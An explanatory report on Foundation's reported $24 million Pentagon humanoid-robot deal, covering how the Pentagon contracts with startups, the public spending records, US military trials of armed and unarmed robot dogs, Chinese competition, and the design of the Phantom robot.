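# Foundation's reported $24 million Pentagon deal and US military trials of humanoid and legged robots

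## What was reported in April 2026, and how the Pentagon buys robots from startups

Foundation Future Industries is a San Francisco startup that makes a humanoid robot called Phantom. On 3 April 2026, the news site Semafor reported that the company had recently signed a $24 million deal with the Pentagon and had begun tests in Ukraine with robots that could inspect and transport weapons. Semafor described Foundation as one of several startups, including Scout AI, hoping to build robot forces for the US military. It also reported that the military was testing robot dogs for reconnaissance.

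Foundation's founder, Sankaet Pathak, told Semafor that the company wanted "to validate this year and scale next year", with front-line deployments to follow. Semafor's short item didn't include the contracting office, the type of contract or the number of robots, so the $24 million figure could mean several quite different things.

Others later disputed both the deal and the Ukraine tests. In November 2026, according to Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields*, federal spending records showed no such contract in Foundation's name, and the Ukrainian defence-technology organisation Brave1 confirmed that no demonstrations had taken place.

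### Three kinds of machine, and who is driving

A humanoid robot, such as Phantom, has a head, a torso, arms and usually two legs. The argument for this shape is that doors, stairs, vehicles and hand tools already fit people, so a machine with roughly human proportions could use them without modification. A quadruped, or robot dog, walks on four legs, which makes it steadier than a humanoid and lets it climb steps or rubble that would stop small wheels. It typically carries cameras and other sensors. An unmanned ground vehicle is a wheeled or tracked vehicle with nobody aboard, sometimes as simple as a motorised cart.

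Only the carts have a large combat record. Ukraine's ground vehicles ran 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, by the Ukrainian defence ministry's count as cited in Nexithon Technologies' *Ground Robots Ran 112,000 Missions This Year* (2026). Most of that work was bringing up ammunition, food and water and taking out the wounded. Croxton's *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (2026) reported that many of the American vehicles are more complicated than the expendable ones Kyiv buys.

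Any of these machines can be operated remotely by a person (teleoperation), run autonomously, or combine the two. Suppose a tracked vehicle has to bring water to a trench. Under teleoperation, a soldier some distance back watches the vehicle's camera feed and steers with a hand controller, but can't steer if jamming cuts the radio link. If the vehicle is autonomous, the soldier marks the trench on a map and the software picks the route, including the detour around a fallen tree. Videos of robots at work often don't show how much of the movement a person off camera controlled, which matters a good deal when a company uses such a video as evidence of what its robot can do.

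Scout AI mainly makes software. Its product, Fury, is a vision-language-action model, an AI model that turns camera images and instructions in words into commands for a vehicle's controls. The company came out of secrecy with $15 million from investors. Lowenstein Sandler, the law firm that represented it at the time, describes Fury as a model for uncrewed systems on land, at sea, in the air and in space.

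### Small research contracts: SBIR

A young company with no defence record often starts with Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a programme Congress created in 1982. Federal agencies with outside research budgets of $100 million or more must set aside 3.2% of that money for it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) explains. Eleven agencies take part. The Pentagon has the largest budget, $2.3 billion for SBIR and a sister programme in which small firms work with research institutions, according to *Participating Federal Agencies* on the government's SBIR site.

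The programme has three phases. Phase I pays a company to test whether an idea is feasible. It lasts six to twelve months, according to *Agencies Post Solicitations*, another page of the same site, and the Pentagon usually pays $50,000 to $250,000 for it. Phase II continues the research for about two years, and the Pentagon usually pays $800,000 to $1.83 million. The government-wide guideline maximums are somewhat higher, at $323,090 for Phase I and $2,153,927 for Phase II, according to OpenGrants' *What are SBIR and STTR grants?*. Companies compete for both phases.

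The *Policy Directives* of the Small Business Administration, which oversees the programme, define Phase III as work that derives from, extends or completes earlier SBIR work but is funded from outside the SBIR programme. An agency may award a Phase III contract without a new competition, because the company has already won one. The rules don't limit the contract's value, its duration or how many years may pass after the earlier phase. It can be a subcontract, and it can pay for further research or finished products. So the term "Phase III contract" in a press release shows that the company, or one it has acquired, did earlier SBIR work, but gives little indication of whether the military has ordered any robots.

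A $24 million deal is about eleven times the guideline maximum for a Phase II award, so it could hardly be one ordinary SBIR research contract. It would have to be a Phase III award, several awards combined, or something outside SBIR.

The programme's legal authority expired on 30 September 2025, which halted new awards across the government, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The Senate passed a renewal on 3 March 2026 and the House passed it on 17 March. President Trump signed it on 13 April, ten days after Semafor's report, and it runs to 30 September 2031. The lapse is weak evidence against the reported deal, since Phase III money comes from other budgets and many Pentagon contracts have nothing to do with SBIR. But it does make a new Phase I or Phase II award an unlikely explanation.

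The renewal also created a larger award of up to $30 million for companies that have already had a Phase II. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company must match the money dollar for dollar from new private capital or from federal funds outside the two small-business programmes. At the Pentagon, a senior acquisition official must also commit to including the technology in the department's multi-year budget plan. Such an award could reach the size Semafor reported, but the law that authorises it did not exist on 3 April.

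### Prototype agreements, and the distance to an order

The other important route for robot startups is the other-transaction agreement, a binding contract that the Pentagon negotiates outside the standard federal purchasing rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists its uses as research, prototypes, and follow-on production of successful prototypes.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has found that companies new to defence worry about intellectual property, slow awards and the special accounting systems that standard contracts can require. Other transactions appeal to startups because the two sides can negotiate most of those terms from scratch. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) points out that this can weaken oversight of what contractors spend. The legal definition of a prototype is also broad,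 and includes proofs of concept and new military uses of commercial products. The Pentagon must meet one of four further conditions, and can do so by including a company that does not normally work on defence.

In fiscal year 2016 the Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through other transaction agreements. By 2024 the yearly total had passed $18 billion, by GAO's count, and about 90% of the money from 2021 to 2024 went to prototypes. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) describes executive orders and directives that call for wider use of the agreements, but the law still requires a research or prototype project. MITRE suggests that Congress could loosen that requirement.

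A prototype agreement pays a company to build something and find out whether it works, while an order pays for equipment that troops will use. If the Pentagon awarded the prototype agreement competitively and the prototype succeeds, it may go straight to production with the same company, which is why startups value these agreements. Nobody, including the Pentagon, seems to know how often that happens. GAO checked 48 contracts that the department had reported as standard production contracts growing out of prototypes, and found that only seven were standard production contracts. Some prototypes fail. The Army used an other transaction to develop a longer-range howitzer, but cancelled the effort after finding that the upgraded gun could not withstand repeated firing.

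Ground robots were early on this path in 2026. Williams (2026) reported in *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production* that the Marine Corps signed its first such contract in June, worth nearly $20 million, for vehicles for its air-defence units. In August the Army picked six companies to build prototype supply vehicles for infantry under other transactions, with an operational assessment due in early 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies. The Marine contract is smaller than the $24 million deal Semafor reported, but a production contract is considerably stronger evidence that a service has settled on a machine than a research agreement would be.

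### Ceilings, obligations and what the public record misses

A contract's dollar value can be unclear even when the type of contract is known. The ceiling is the most a contract may pay over its whole life, while an obligation is money the government has legally committed so far, and the two can differ greatly. According to GAO, the Army's agreement with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets was originally worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. After technical trouble and a cut in the programme's scale, the Army had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025, roughly 6% of the original ceiling.

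A prime contractor signs with the government and can pay subcontractors, under separate contracts, to do part of the work. A subcontractor can therefore truthfully describe its work as Pentagon-funded without holding any contract with the Pentagon.

The usual place to check such claims is USAspending, the federal government's public spending database. For a standard contract, it lists the recipient, the awarding agency, a short description and the money obligated. Most contracts appear within five days, but Pentagon contracts appear only after 90 days, according to the site's guide, *About the Data* (2025). If the Pentagon had signed a contract on the day of Semafor's report, it would have appeared in early July, so the lack of a record in April would have been weak evidence against the deal.

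Subcontract records are patchier. Prime contractors must report any subcontract of $30,000 or more and enter the data themselves. The guide warns of late and inconsistent reports, and of duplicates that can push the recorded total for subcontracts above the value of the prime award. New controls from March 2025 should stop further duplicates.

Other transactions are the biggest gap. GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2023) found over $40 billion of them missing from USAspending. The law does not require agencies to report them there, and as of February 2026 Congress had not changed it. Poulson noted in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access* that even the headset agreement is absent. It appears only in a separate federal contracting database, where viewing the details now requires a login.

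That second database can name the wrong company. About half of the Pentagon's prototype money under other transactions goes through consortia, which are membership groups whose managers pass the work on to individual companies. GAO checked 2,431 consortium records from 2023 and 2024 and found that 395 named the manager as the company doing the work.

So an empty search for a startup's name is strong evidence against a standard prime contract more than 90 days old, but much weaker evidence against a subcontract or an other transaction. A careful check would also cover subsidiaries, prime contractors and the second database.

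An invented example puts these pieces together. Suppose the Army signs a contract with Company A to develop a robot that carries supplies. The ceiling is $20 million. The Army has obligated $8 million so far, and out of that Company A has passed $2 million to Startup B for the robot's arms. Three reporters could write three accurate headlines:

| Invented headline | What the figure measures |
|---|---|
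| "Company A wins Army robot contract worth up to $20 million" | The ceiling, which the Army may never reach |
| "Army commits $8 million to supply robot" | The obligation to date |
| "Startup B gets $2 million in Pentagon-funded work" | The subcontract, which is part of the $8 million |

Combining them can mislead readers. The headline "Startup B in $20 million Pentagon deal" attaches the prime contractor's ceiling to the subcontractor and overstates Startup B's share tenfold, even though every name and number in it comes from a real document in this example. Adding the $8 million and the $2 million would count the same money twice. A reader who looked up Startup B on USAspending would find no prime contract, only a $2 million subcontract, and only if Company A had filed its report.

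## Robot dogs in the US military, from base patrols to reconnaissance trials, 2020 to 2026

Quadrupeds were the first legged robots that US forces used regularly, and had been in use for about five years when Semafor reported Foundation's humanoid deal. Their history gives a rough idea of how far and how slowly the Pentagon adopts legged robots. The services bought small batches for guard duty, then ran trials, some with weapons. In December 2025, the US military still had no formal requirement for quadrupeds, according to the leading supplier.

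### Guard duty at Tyndall

Most of this history involves the Vision 60, a robot dog made by Ghost Robotics of Philadelphia. The company's chief executive, Gavin Kenneally, had earlier worked on Army-funded research into four-legged movement at the University of Pennsylvania, according to *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, Reuters, 2026). In 2020 the Air Force tried a prototype in an exercise for its Advanced Battle Management System, a project to collect and combine data from many sources.

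Robot dogs began regular work at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, which the Air Force was rebuilding after a hurricane and wanted to use as a showcase for new technology. Several organisations on the base had been preparing the robots since July 2020. On 10 November they showed them to the general in charge of Air Force installations, according to Airman Price's Air Force article *Computerized canines to join Team Tyndall*. Another Air Force article, Del Valle's *Robot dogs arrive at Tyndall AFB*, reported that the first robots for regular duty arrived on 22 March 2021. They went to the 325th Security Forces Squadron, which guards the base. The batch consisted of four prototypes, according to Shephard Media's *USAF supports testing of AI and robotic dogs*.

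The robots would walk a set path through parts of the base that people and cars can't easily reach, and the squadron would keep its living dogs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Tyndall is DOD's First Base to Adopt Robot Dogs*. Mark Shackley, who managed the security forces programme at Tyndall, told Del Valle that human guards could then concentrate on more important areas. The robots could patrol semi-autonomously or under an operator's direct control, through command software from Immersive Wisdom.

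These articles date from the robots' arrival or shortly before, so they describe what the Air Force hoped for. They don't show whether the patrols caught anyone, how often the robots broke down, or whether a fixed camera would have done as well.

### Inspection, bomb disposal and Spot

In July 2022 the Space Force demonstrated Vision 60s at Cape Canaveral, Florida, for patrols and damage inspection. Inspection was an easy next step from guarding a fence because both jobs need much the same equipment. A robot that walks around a launch site and sends back pictures saves someone a long and possibly dangerous walk.

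Bomb disposal is harder, because the robot has to handle objects. Military bomb squads have used small tracked robots with arms for decades, while a quadruped without an arm can only inspect a device. Users in the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force told Ghost Robotics that an arm would make the Vision 60 more useful for disposing of explosives and for breaching (forcing a way into a building). Kenneally told the defence publication Janes that the company had built an arm and sold some to customers it wouldn't name (Roaten, *Ghost Robotics unveils new robotic arm for UGV*). Those sales are evidence of demand, but not of how well the arm handles a live device.

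Spot, the best-known American quadruped, has had less military use. Marines tested an early version at Quantico, Virginia, in September 2015, sending it through woods and into buildings ahead of troops. That model weighed about 70 kilograms, and the Marine Corps didn't adopt it. Spot's maker, Boston Dynamics of Massachusetts, began leasing a smaller, fully electric version to customers in 2019. In 2022, the company joined other robot makers in pledging not to arm their general-purpose machines.

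Police have since tested that version in a situation familiar to soldiers. In March 2024 the Massachusetts State Police sent a Spot into a house in Barnstable where an armed man had barricaded himself. The robot found him in the basement, and he shot it three times, damaging it. The police learned where he was, and no officer was hurt. One incident doesn't show how often this would work, but it is the clearest American example of the use that Ghost Robotics now promotes to the Army.

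### How a quadruped works, and what legs cost

Each leg on a robot dog has three motors, two at the hip and one at the knee. The control software picks a gait, a repeating pattern of steps such as a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together. Hundreds of times a second, the software reads the angle of every joint and a motion sensor in the body, estimates whether the robot is starting to tip, and adjusts how hard each foot pushes and where the next one lands. If a foot meets a kerb earlier than expected, the motors register the resistance and the leg adapts. The Vision 60s at Tyndall had a crouch mode, which lowers the centre of gravity, and a high-step mode for awkward ground.

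Even under teleoperation, a soldier only steers the robot as a whole, and software controls the legs. The control link is a particular weak point for quadrupeds because legs are most useful in buildings and tunnels, where concrete and earth block radio signals. A robot with some autonomy may be able to finish its route or walk back after losing contact, but the soldier can no longer see its camera feed.

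According to Del Valle, the Tyndall robots carried 14 sensors to cover all directions and could work from −40 to 55 degrees Celsius. Shephard Media added that these included thermal and infrared video, which is what makes a night patrol possible. The makers' approximate figures for the two American machines are as follows:

| Maker's figure | Vision 60 | Spot |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 51 kg | 33 kg |
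| Payload | 10 kg | 14 kg |
| Top speed | 3 metres per second | 1.6 metres per second |
| Walking time on one battery | 3 hours | 90 minutes |

Spot moves at a brisk human walk and the Vision 60 at a jog. Makers measure such figures in good conditions, and a full load, steep ground or cold weather will shorten how long the robots can walk.

Legged robots can cope with stairs, rubble, and ground broken up by roots or ditches. The Army Research Laboratory developed its own quadruped, LLAMA, because its researchers thought legs would let robots go to new places. Their next task was to make it lighter so that it could move faster, according to Cowan's *US Army advances robotics development*.

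Weight is a constant problem for walking machines. A standing quadruped has to run its motors to hold itself up, whereas a parked cart uses almost no energy. It also has twelve powered joints that can fail. *Marines test robotic mule that could carry weapons, sensors* (South, 2024) reports that the Marines have tried a robotic mule to lighten the load on foot troops. The Army's eight-wheeled vehicle of this type carries about 450 kilograms, some 45 times the Vision 60's payload. This gap helps explain why wheeled and tracked vehicles haul loads in Ukraine, while quadrupeds carry cameras.

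The one serious American attempt at a legged pack animal ended in 2015 because the robot was too noisy. Boston Dynamics built LS3 for the Marines and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It could carry about 180 kilograms over rough country, but Marines who tried it concluded that the noise of its petrol engine would give away their position. Later quadrupeds used batteries, which eliminated the engine noise but also most of the carrying capacity.

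### Trials with weapons, 2021 to 2026

In October 2021, at the Army's main trade show in Washington, a small company called Sword Defense Systems displayed the first armed Vision 60 to get wide attention. The robot carried a remotely operated 6.5-millimetre rifle on its back, and Sword claimed an effective range of 1,200 metres. The company's prototype showed that a gun could be fitted to the robot, but it was not evidence that the Army wanted one or that the gun could hit anything at that distance.

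In September 2023, Marines at the Twentynine Palms desert training base in California fired an M72 anti-tank rocket launcher from a four-legged robot they called a robotic goat. A training unit there ran the test with the Office of Naval Research to find out whether a Marine could fire the launcher remotely, because firing it from the shoulder gives away the Marine's position. The test was a proof of concept, and no purchase followed directly from it. In photographs, the robot looked like a Go1, a cheap model made by the Chinese company Unitree.

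In May 2024, officials of US Special Operations Command disclosed that they were looking at weapons mounted on robot dogs, White reports in *US special forces testing lethal Q-UGVs*. A spokesperson confirmed two candidates, a 40-millimetre grenade launcher and a 12-gauge shotgun, both from the Australian company Skyborne Technologies. Defence sources told White that the launcher could fire up to five rounds and the shotgun up to ten.

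In the same month it emerged that Marine special operations troops had two Vision 60s with remotely operated rifles from another company, Onyx Industries. Onyx's system uses software to detect and track people, vehicles and drones, but an operator decides whether to fire. The Marines' special operations command said it was evaluating the robots and that carrying weapons was only one of several possible uses, which also included reconnaissance and surveillance.

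The Army tested a Vision 60 with a rifle in a rotating mount as a defence against small drones, first at Fort Drum, New York, in August 2024 and then at a test centre in Saudi Arabia in September. Cheap drones had become a serious threat to American troops in the Middle East, and an armed robot could in principle move with the soldiers it protects. The public record of these tests is mostly photographs and short captions, which show that the Army took the robot to ranges in both countries but contain very little information about its accuracy. Accuracy is the difficult part, because a small drone is fast and a 51-kilogram robot shifts under recoil.

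Skyborne's work has gone furthest, and its armed robot, CODiAQ (Controller Operated Direct Action Quadruped), has a published price. Skyborne builds it on the Vision 60 and adds its own targeting software, but the robot can't fire without an operator's command, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. The trade site NextGen Defense reported that one person can control it with a handheld remote, that it can also move on its own, and that troops can learn to use it in a few days.

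In 2026 the Pentagon gave CODiAQ a limited safety release, according to a company announcement carried by HeliOps. The release followed government safety tests at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, and lets troops begin operational tests and what the Pentagon calls combat evaluations. The $6.5 million fixed-price contract covers 14 robots, 28 weapon payloads, training, and two years of maintenance. That averages about $464,000 per robot, including two weapons and support. The government's programme manager, Michael Trexler, expected to deliver the robots and start live-fire training in October 2026. Several units under Special Operations Command and one foreign ally had asked to take part.

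A safety release means that testers judged the robot safe enough for trained troops to evaluate under set conditions. The evaluation itself is meant to determine whether the robot is useful in combat. The $6.5 million for 14 machines also comes from a research and testing budget, but it is still a useful comparison for Foundation's claim. The reported humanoid deal was nearly four times as large, for a kind of robot with a much shorter military record.

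### Reconnaissance, and the missing requirement

Semafor reported in April 2026 that the military was testing quadrupeds for reconnaissance, but it named no unit or machine. The special operations evaluations partly fit that description, since armed robots also carry cameras. The best public account of what the Army wants is Roaten's December 2025 interview with Kenneally.

Army officials have said they want robots to make first contact with an enemy in many kinds of combat. Clearing a building is the standard example. Kenneally argued that the first person through the door takes most of the casualties, so it would be better to "let the robot get shot at" and have it report what is inside. He said the new arm lets a Vision 60 enter a room without help. The arm can also raise cameras to give the low robot a higher view.

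Kenneally has a commercial interest in the robot, which faces strong competition from small drones. The Army already buys the Black Hornet, a miniature helicopter drone, partly so that soldiers can look into a room before they enter. A small drone is faster than a quadruped and flies over obstacles that a quadruped has to climb. But it can't open a closed door, and it stays up for well under an hour, while a quadruped can lie in a corner and watch for much longer. The case for legged robots is therefore strongest in closed buildings, in tunnels and on long watches, and fairly weak in open country.

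Kenneally also told Janes that the US military still had no requirement for quadrupeds. A requirement is a service's formal statement that it needs a capability, and large purchase programmes normally start with one. Without it, units can buy a few robots from local or research budgets, as Tyndall did, but nobody is planning for hundreds. Ghost Robotics expected new money in 2026 under a contract with the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command, a research organisation. Suppliers have an incentive to overstate demand, so Kenneally's statement is fairly strong evidence that five years of patrols and trials had not produced a regular purchase programme by the end of 2025.

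### Korean owners and Chinese competitors

Ghost Robotics has been majority South Korean-owned since July 2024, when LIG Nex1, a maker of missiles and other military equipment, completed its purchase of 60% of the company for about $240 million. The deal, agreed in December 2023, valued Ghost Robotics at about $400 million. Boston Dynamics also has a South Korean majority owner, the carmaker Hyundai, which took control in 2021. The US government has treated ownership by companies from South Korea, a treaty ally, as acceptable, and worries instead about China, above all the Chinese robot maker Unitree.

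Unitree and Ghost Robotics draw on the same research. Martina reported, citing a former defence official and three researchers on the project, that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on advances that the Army Research Laboratory and other US military programmes had funded. One of the researchers, Ben Katz, helped develop the Mini Cheetah robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". According to Martina, Unitree did nothing underhanded, because the researchers had published their findings openly.

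Unitree launched the Go2 in 2023 at $1,600 and, according to its own filings, sold more than 18,000 quadrupeds and 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Ghost Robotics makes tougher, more expensive machines for special forces in small numbers. The Go2 isn't a direct substitute for them, because it would probably not survive a winter of patrols. But its low price has military value on missions where forces are willing to lose the robot to enemy fire.

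Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot in an exercise with Chinese troops, although the company says its products are for civilian use. In June 2024, after similar footage appeared of robot dogs armed with rifles, members of Congress wanted US military officials to examine the threat (Shane, 2024, *Chinese military’s rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress*).

Most of the actual limits came in 2026. On 8 June the Pentagon added 65 names to its list of Chinese military companies, by the count in WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Unitree was one of them. Private American buyers can still deal with Unitree, since being listed isn't a sanction. But from 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts directly with listed companies, and a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon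 adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. The ban on indirect contracts matters more for cheap robots, because a military unit is likely to buy them through an American dealer.

On 28 July, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before they can be sold in the United States, stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including quadrupeds and humanoids. It acted on the instructions of national security agencies, which had warned that foreign governments could spy through such robots or control them remotely. The rule applies to robots made in any foreign country, including South Korea, but not to those made in a Korean-owned factory in the United States. The Pentagon can exempt products it judges safe. According to the FCC's fact sheet (2026), models approved earlier can stay on sale, and the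 rule doesn't affect purchases or use by the federal government. Military buying is therefore left to other laws, and the rule protects American robot makers only in the civilian market.

Congress is considering several bills to restrict foreign-made robots. In March 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by foreign adversaries, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Schumer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans’ Data from Foreign Adversaries* (2026). The ban on operating them would also cover robots that military units already own, such as a robotic goat from Unitree. The GUARD Act, a House bill introduced in June, would restrict imports of quadruped and humanoid robots through the Federal Communications Commission, according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar,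 Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026).

The annual defence bill that the House passed on 22 July contains a different GUARD Act. This one would bar the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). The House thus approved purchasing rules for military humanoids when the services had not yet set a requirement even for robot dogs.

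## How Foundation began and what its Phantom robot is, 2024 to 2025

Foundation is much younger than the makers of robot dogs. Sankaet Pathak, Arjun Sethi and Mike LeBlanc founded it in April 2024 as Foundation Robotics Labs. It first pitched investors on humanoids for factories and warehouses, and eventually for homes. By the end of 2025 it was promoting the same robot as able to carry weapons into battle.

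LeBlanc served 14 years in the Marine Corps and then co-founded Cobalt Robotics, which made robotic security guards. Oitzman (2025) reports in *From combat to space* that he raised $120 million for Cobalt and led a team of 250. Sethi ran Tribe Capital, a venture capital firm. Pathak had studied electrical engineering but had worked in banking software. He told Asplund in *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics* that he started with software only because nobody would fund the hardware company he wanted to build.

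### Synapse, Tribe Capital and General Motors

Pathak's previous company, Synapse, connected financial apps such as Mercury and Dave to insured banks, so that the apps could offer accounts without being banks. The banks held the customers' money, and both the banks and Synapse kept records of it. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, the month Foundation began, after some of Synapse's largest clients left over disagreements about customer balances. The bankruptcy trustee reported that the banks held $85 million less than they owed depositors. More than 100,000 Americans with a combined $265 million in deposits lost access to their money for over a month, according to a June 2024 CNBC report republished by NECN.

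Synapse and its partner banks disputed who was responsible. In American Banker's *Former Synapse CEO raises $11 million for his new robotics startup*, one industry critic said the banks might share some of the blame, and a consultant thought Pathak was unlikely to be personally liable for Synapse's debts. Todd Baker of Columbia University thought excitement about AI had clouded the investors' judgment.

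Pathak announced the $11 million first round in August 2024. According to The Information, as cited by American Banker, Tribe Capital had committed $10 million of it. One of Foundation's founders ran Tribe Capital, so the round was weak evidence that outside investors had examined the company and liked it.

A document Foundation used to seek the last $1 million caused its first public embarrassment. It went to an email group of about 1,500 startup executives and investors, and listed General Motors as a committed investor and first customer, with a targeted purchase order of $300 million. It also described a Foundation team already collecting data in GM's Mexican factory. GM had met Foundation's executives a few times, but its spokesman told CNBC that the carmaker had "never had an agreement of any kind with the company" and called claims to the contrary fabricated. LeBlanc confirmed GM's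 account and said he was embarrassed that such marketing material existed.

At the $150,000 price later reported for a Phantom, a $300 million order would have meant 2,000 robots from a company about two months old. Foundation had told investors about a large customer that did not exist. That is a good reason to look for the customer's account of any later deal, though it doesn't show that later claims were false.

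### Boardwalk Robotics and IHMC

Foundation got much of its link to military research by buying Boardwalk Robotics of Pensacola, Florida. Wilkins (2026), in *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*, dates the purchase to 2024 but does not give a month or price, and neither company appears to have published the terms.

Boardwalk grew out of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a non-profit research institute in the same city. IHMC is best known in robotics for competing in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a Pentagon contest for robots that could work in disaster zones. It came second in the 2015 final, running its own software on a Boston Dynamics humanoid. Robots in the final had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall and climb stairs while the organisers degraded their radio links. IHMC and Boardwalk later built their own humanoid,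 Nadia, with money from the Office of Naval Research and other agencies. They designed it to move through buildings under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

By buying Boardwalk, Foundation gained engineers who had already built a walking humanoid, along with their designs, a working relationship with IHMC and a few small Pentagon contracts. The purchase probably also explains why Foundation's product page describes Phantom as the result of "decades of research and innovation", since Foundation itself was far too young for that. But the page doesn't mention Boardwalk or identify which parts of Phantom came from its designs.

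Focal News calls Boardwalk a subsidiary of Foundation and IHMC its research partner. Foundation did not buy IHMC, so contracts that IHMC wins belong to IHMC. The two Pensacola organisations, Foundation's closest research partners, also kept working under their own names. *Meet 'Alex'* (Curry, 2026) reported that in April 2026 they presented a new humanoid, Alex, which has better hands, perception and teleoperation but no legs. Legs are the feature that sets Phantom apart from simpler machines.

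### The parts of the Phantom MK-1

The first production model, the Phantom MK-1, is about the size of a man. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* gives its height as 5 feet 9 inches (175 centimetres), weight as 176 pounds (80 kilograms) and payload as 44 pounds (20 kilograms). Foundation's page lists it as two inches taller and gives two payloads, 40 and 20 kilograms. Pathak had told Asplund in early 2025 that the robot was about 5 feet 6 inches tall and that the next generation would be taller, so some of the figures may describe different versions.

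Most reports use the lower payload. It is twice what a Vision 60 robot dog carries and about a twentieth of the load of the Army's eight-wheeled infantry vehicle. A full 20-litre water can would weigh slightly more. Phantom's listed walking speed, 1.7 metres per second, is almost the same as Spot's.

The upper body has 19 degrees of freedom, meaning independent joint movements such as bending an elbow or turning a wrist. Foundation lists 29 for the whole robot, which leaves ten for the legs if both figures count joints the same way. The hands have five fingers. They are mechanical hands in gloves, and the company plans to replace them, according to Tomorrow's World Today.

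Each powered joint needs an actuator, a motor with gears. An electric motor spins fast with little force, while a knee has to move slowly with great force. Phantom uses cycloidal gears to trade speed for force. The motor turns an off-centre shaft, which pushes a disc with a wavy edge around the inside of a ring of pins. Each full turn of the motor rotates the disc by only one wave, so the joint turns far more slowly than the motor and with much more force. Many pins share the load, which helps the gear survive a jolt when the robot lands badly on one foot.

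Foundation claims a peak turning force of 160 newton-metres for its strongest actuators and 119 for the shoulder. If so, the shoulder could hold about 17 kilograms at the end of a 70-centimetre arm, less the weight of the arm, so Phantom would have to carry heavy loads close to its body. The company also claims that less than one newton-metre is enough to turn the joint from outside. A joint that turns this easily is safer near people, and it lets the software estimate forces from the motor's behaviour without a separate sensor.

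Phantom has eight cameras and no lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Tomorrow's World Today reports that Pathak told CNET his team had cut the number of sensors because their data can conflict with the cameras' data. Using fewer sensors makes the robot simpler and probably cheaper. But ordinary cameras work badly in darkness and smoke, which are common in the buildings and caves where Foundation wants to send Phantom.

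The batteries sit in the upper torso. Foundation's page lists the actuators' voltage but not the robot's running time, which is an important omission for a walking machine. eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* (2026) reported that the MK-1 was not waterproof and lacked the battery life for extended deployments.

### How an instruction becomes a movement

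Phantom's AI system, Cortex, uses two kinds of model. Pathak gave Asplund the example of a person asking the robot for something healthy to eat. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, analyzes the scene, selects an apple and writes a recipe with steps for picking up the apple, taking it to the table and putting it down at specific coordinates. The language model can't work out how to move, so a second model, the action model, turns each step into movements, such as bringing the right hand from one position to another and closing the grip.

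A walking humanoid, like a robot dog, also needs faster, lower-level control software to keep its balance. Foundation lists an actuator response time of under ten milliseconds.

Suppose a soldier tells Phantom to fetch an ammunition box from a truck. The language model breaks the order into walking to the truck, finding the box, gripping both handles and carrying it back. The action model plans the path of each hand. When Phantom lifts the box, the control software leans the robot back slightly so that it doesn't topple forward. If a hand misses its handle, a human operator takes over remotely, completes the grip and returns control. Foundation can then use a recording of the correction to train the action model.

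Pathak thinks the first model is close to a commodity. He said a company could adapt Llama, Meta's openly available language model, for the recipes. The action model was harder because nothing good was available to buy. Foundation chose what he called state-based models, which he considers more efficient when there isn't much training data. He expected it to take about a decade to collect nearly all the data needed for a general model.

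He had a practical reason to limit teleoperation. A robot that works around the clock under constant remote control needs three operators, one per shift, so 10,000 robots would need 30,000 operators. Foundation's specifications don't include how often a person has to step in, which would be the most informative measure of Phantom's autonomy. Teleoperation also depends on a working connection, which is much more likely in a car factory than at the front.

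In late 2025, the company described a stricter division of labour for weapons, in which the AI would handle paths and trajectories and a human operator would decide whether to fire, according to Electronics360.

### What Foundation announced for the MK-2

*Ultimate Warrior?* (Miller, 2025) described the MK-1 as a machine of steel and plastic. Most of the changes planned for the next model, the MK-2, address the MK-1's weaknesses.

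| Feature | MK-1 | MK-2 as announced | Where the MK-2 figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height and weight | 5 ft 9 in, 176 lb | 6 ft, 200 lb | Focal News |
| Main material | Steel and plastic | Aluminium | Focal News |
| Payload | 44 lb | 175 lb, or twice the MK-1's | The Next Web; eWeek |
| Water | Not waterproof | Waterproof | The Next Web |
| Battery | Too short-lived for long deployments | Larger packs | The Next Web |
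| Electronics | More separate parts | Fewer parts, to reduce short circuits | The Next Web |
| Bodywork | Slower and dearer to make | Cast in moulds | The Next Web |

Everything in the MK-2 column comes from the company, and no outsider has published measurements of the robot. The accounts of its payload conflict. One gives twice the MK-1's 44 pounds, or 88 pounds, and the other gives 175. Pathak said on Fox Business that the new model would be the strongest humanoid in the world, and told Focal News that it could pick up a person. Only the higher payload would be enough for a fairly light adult.

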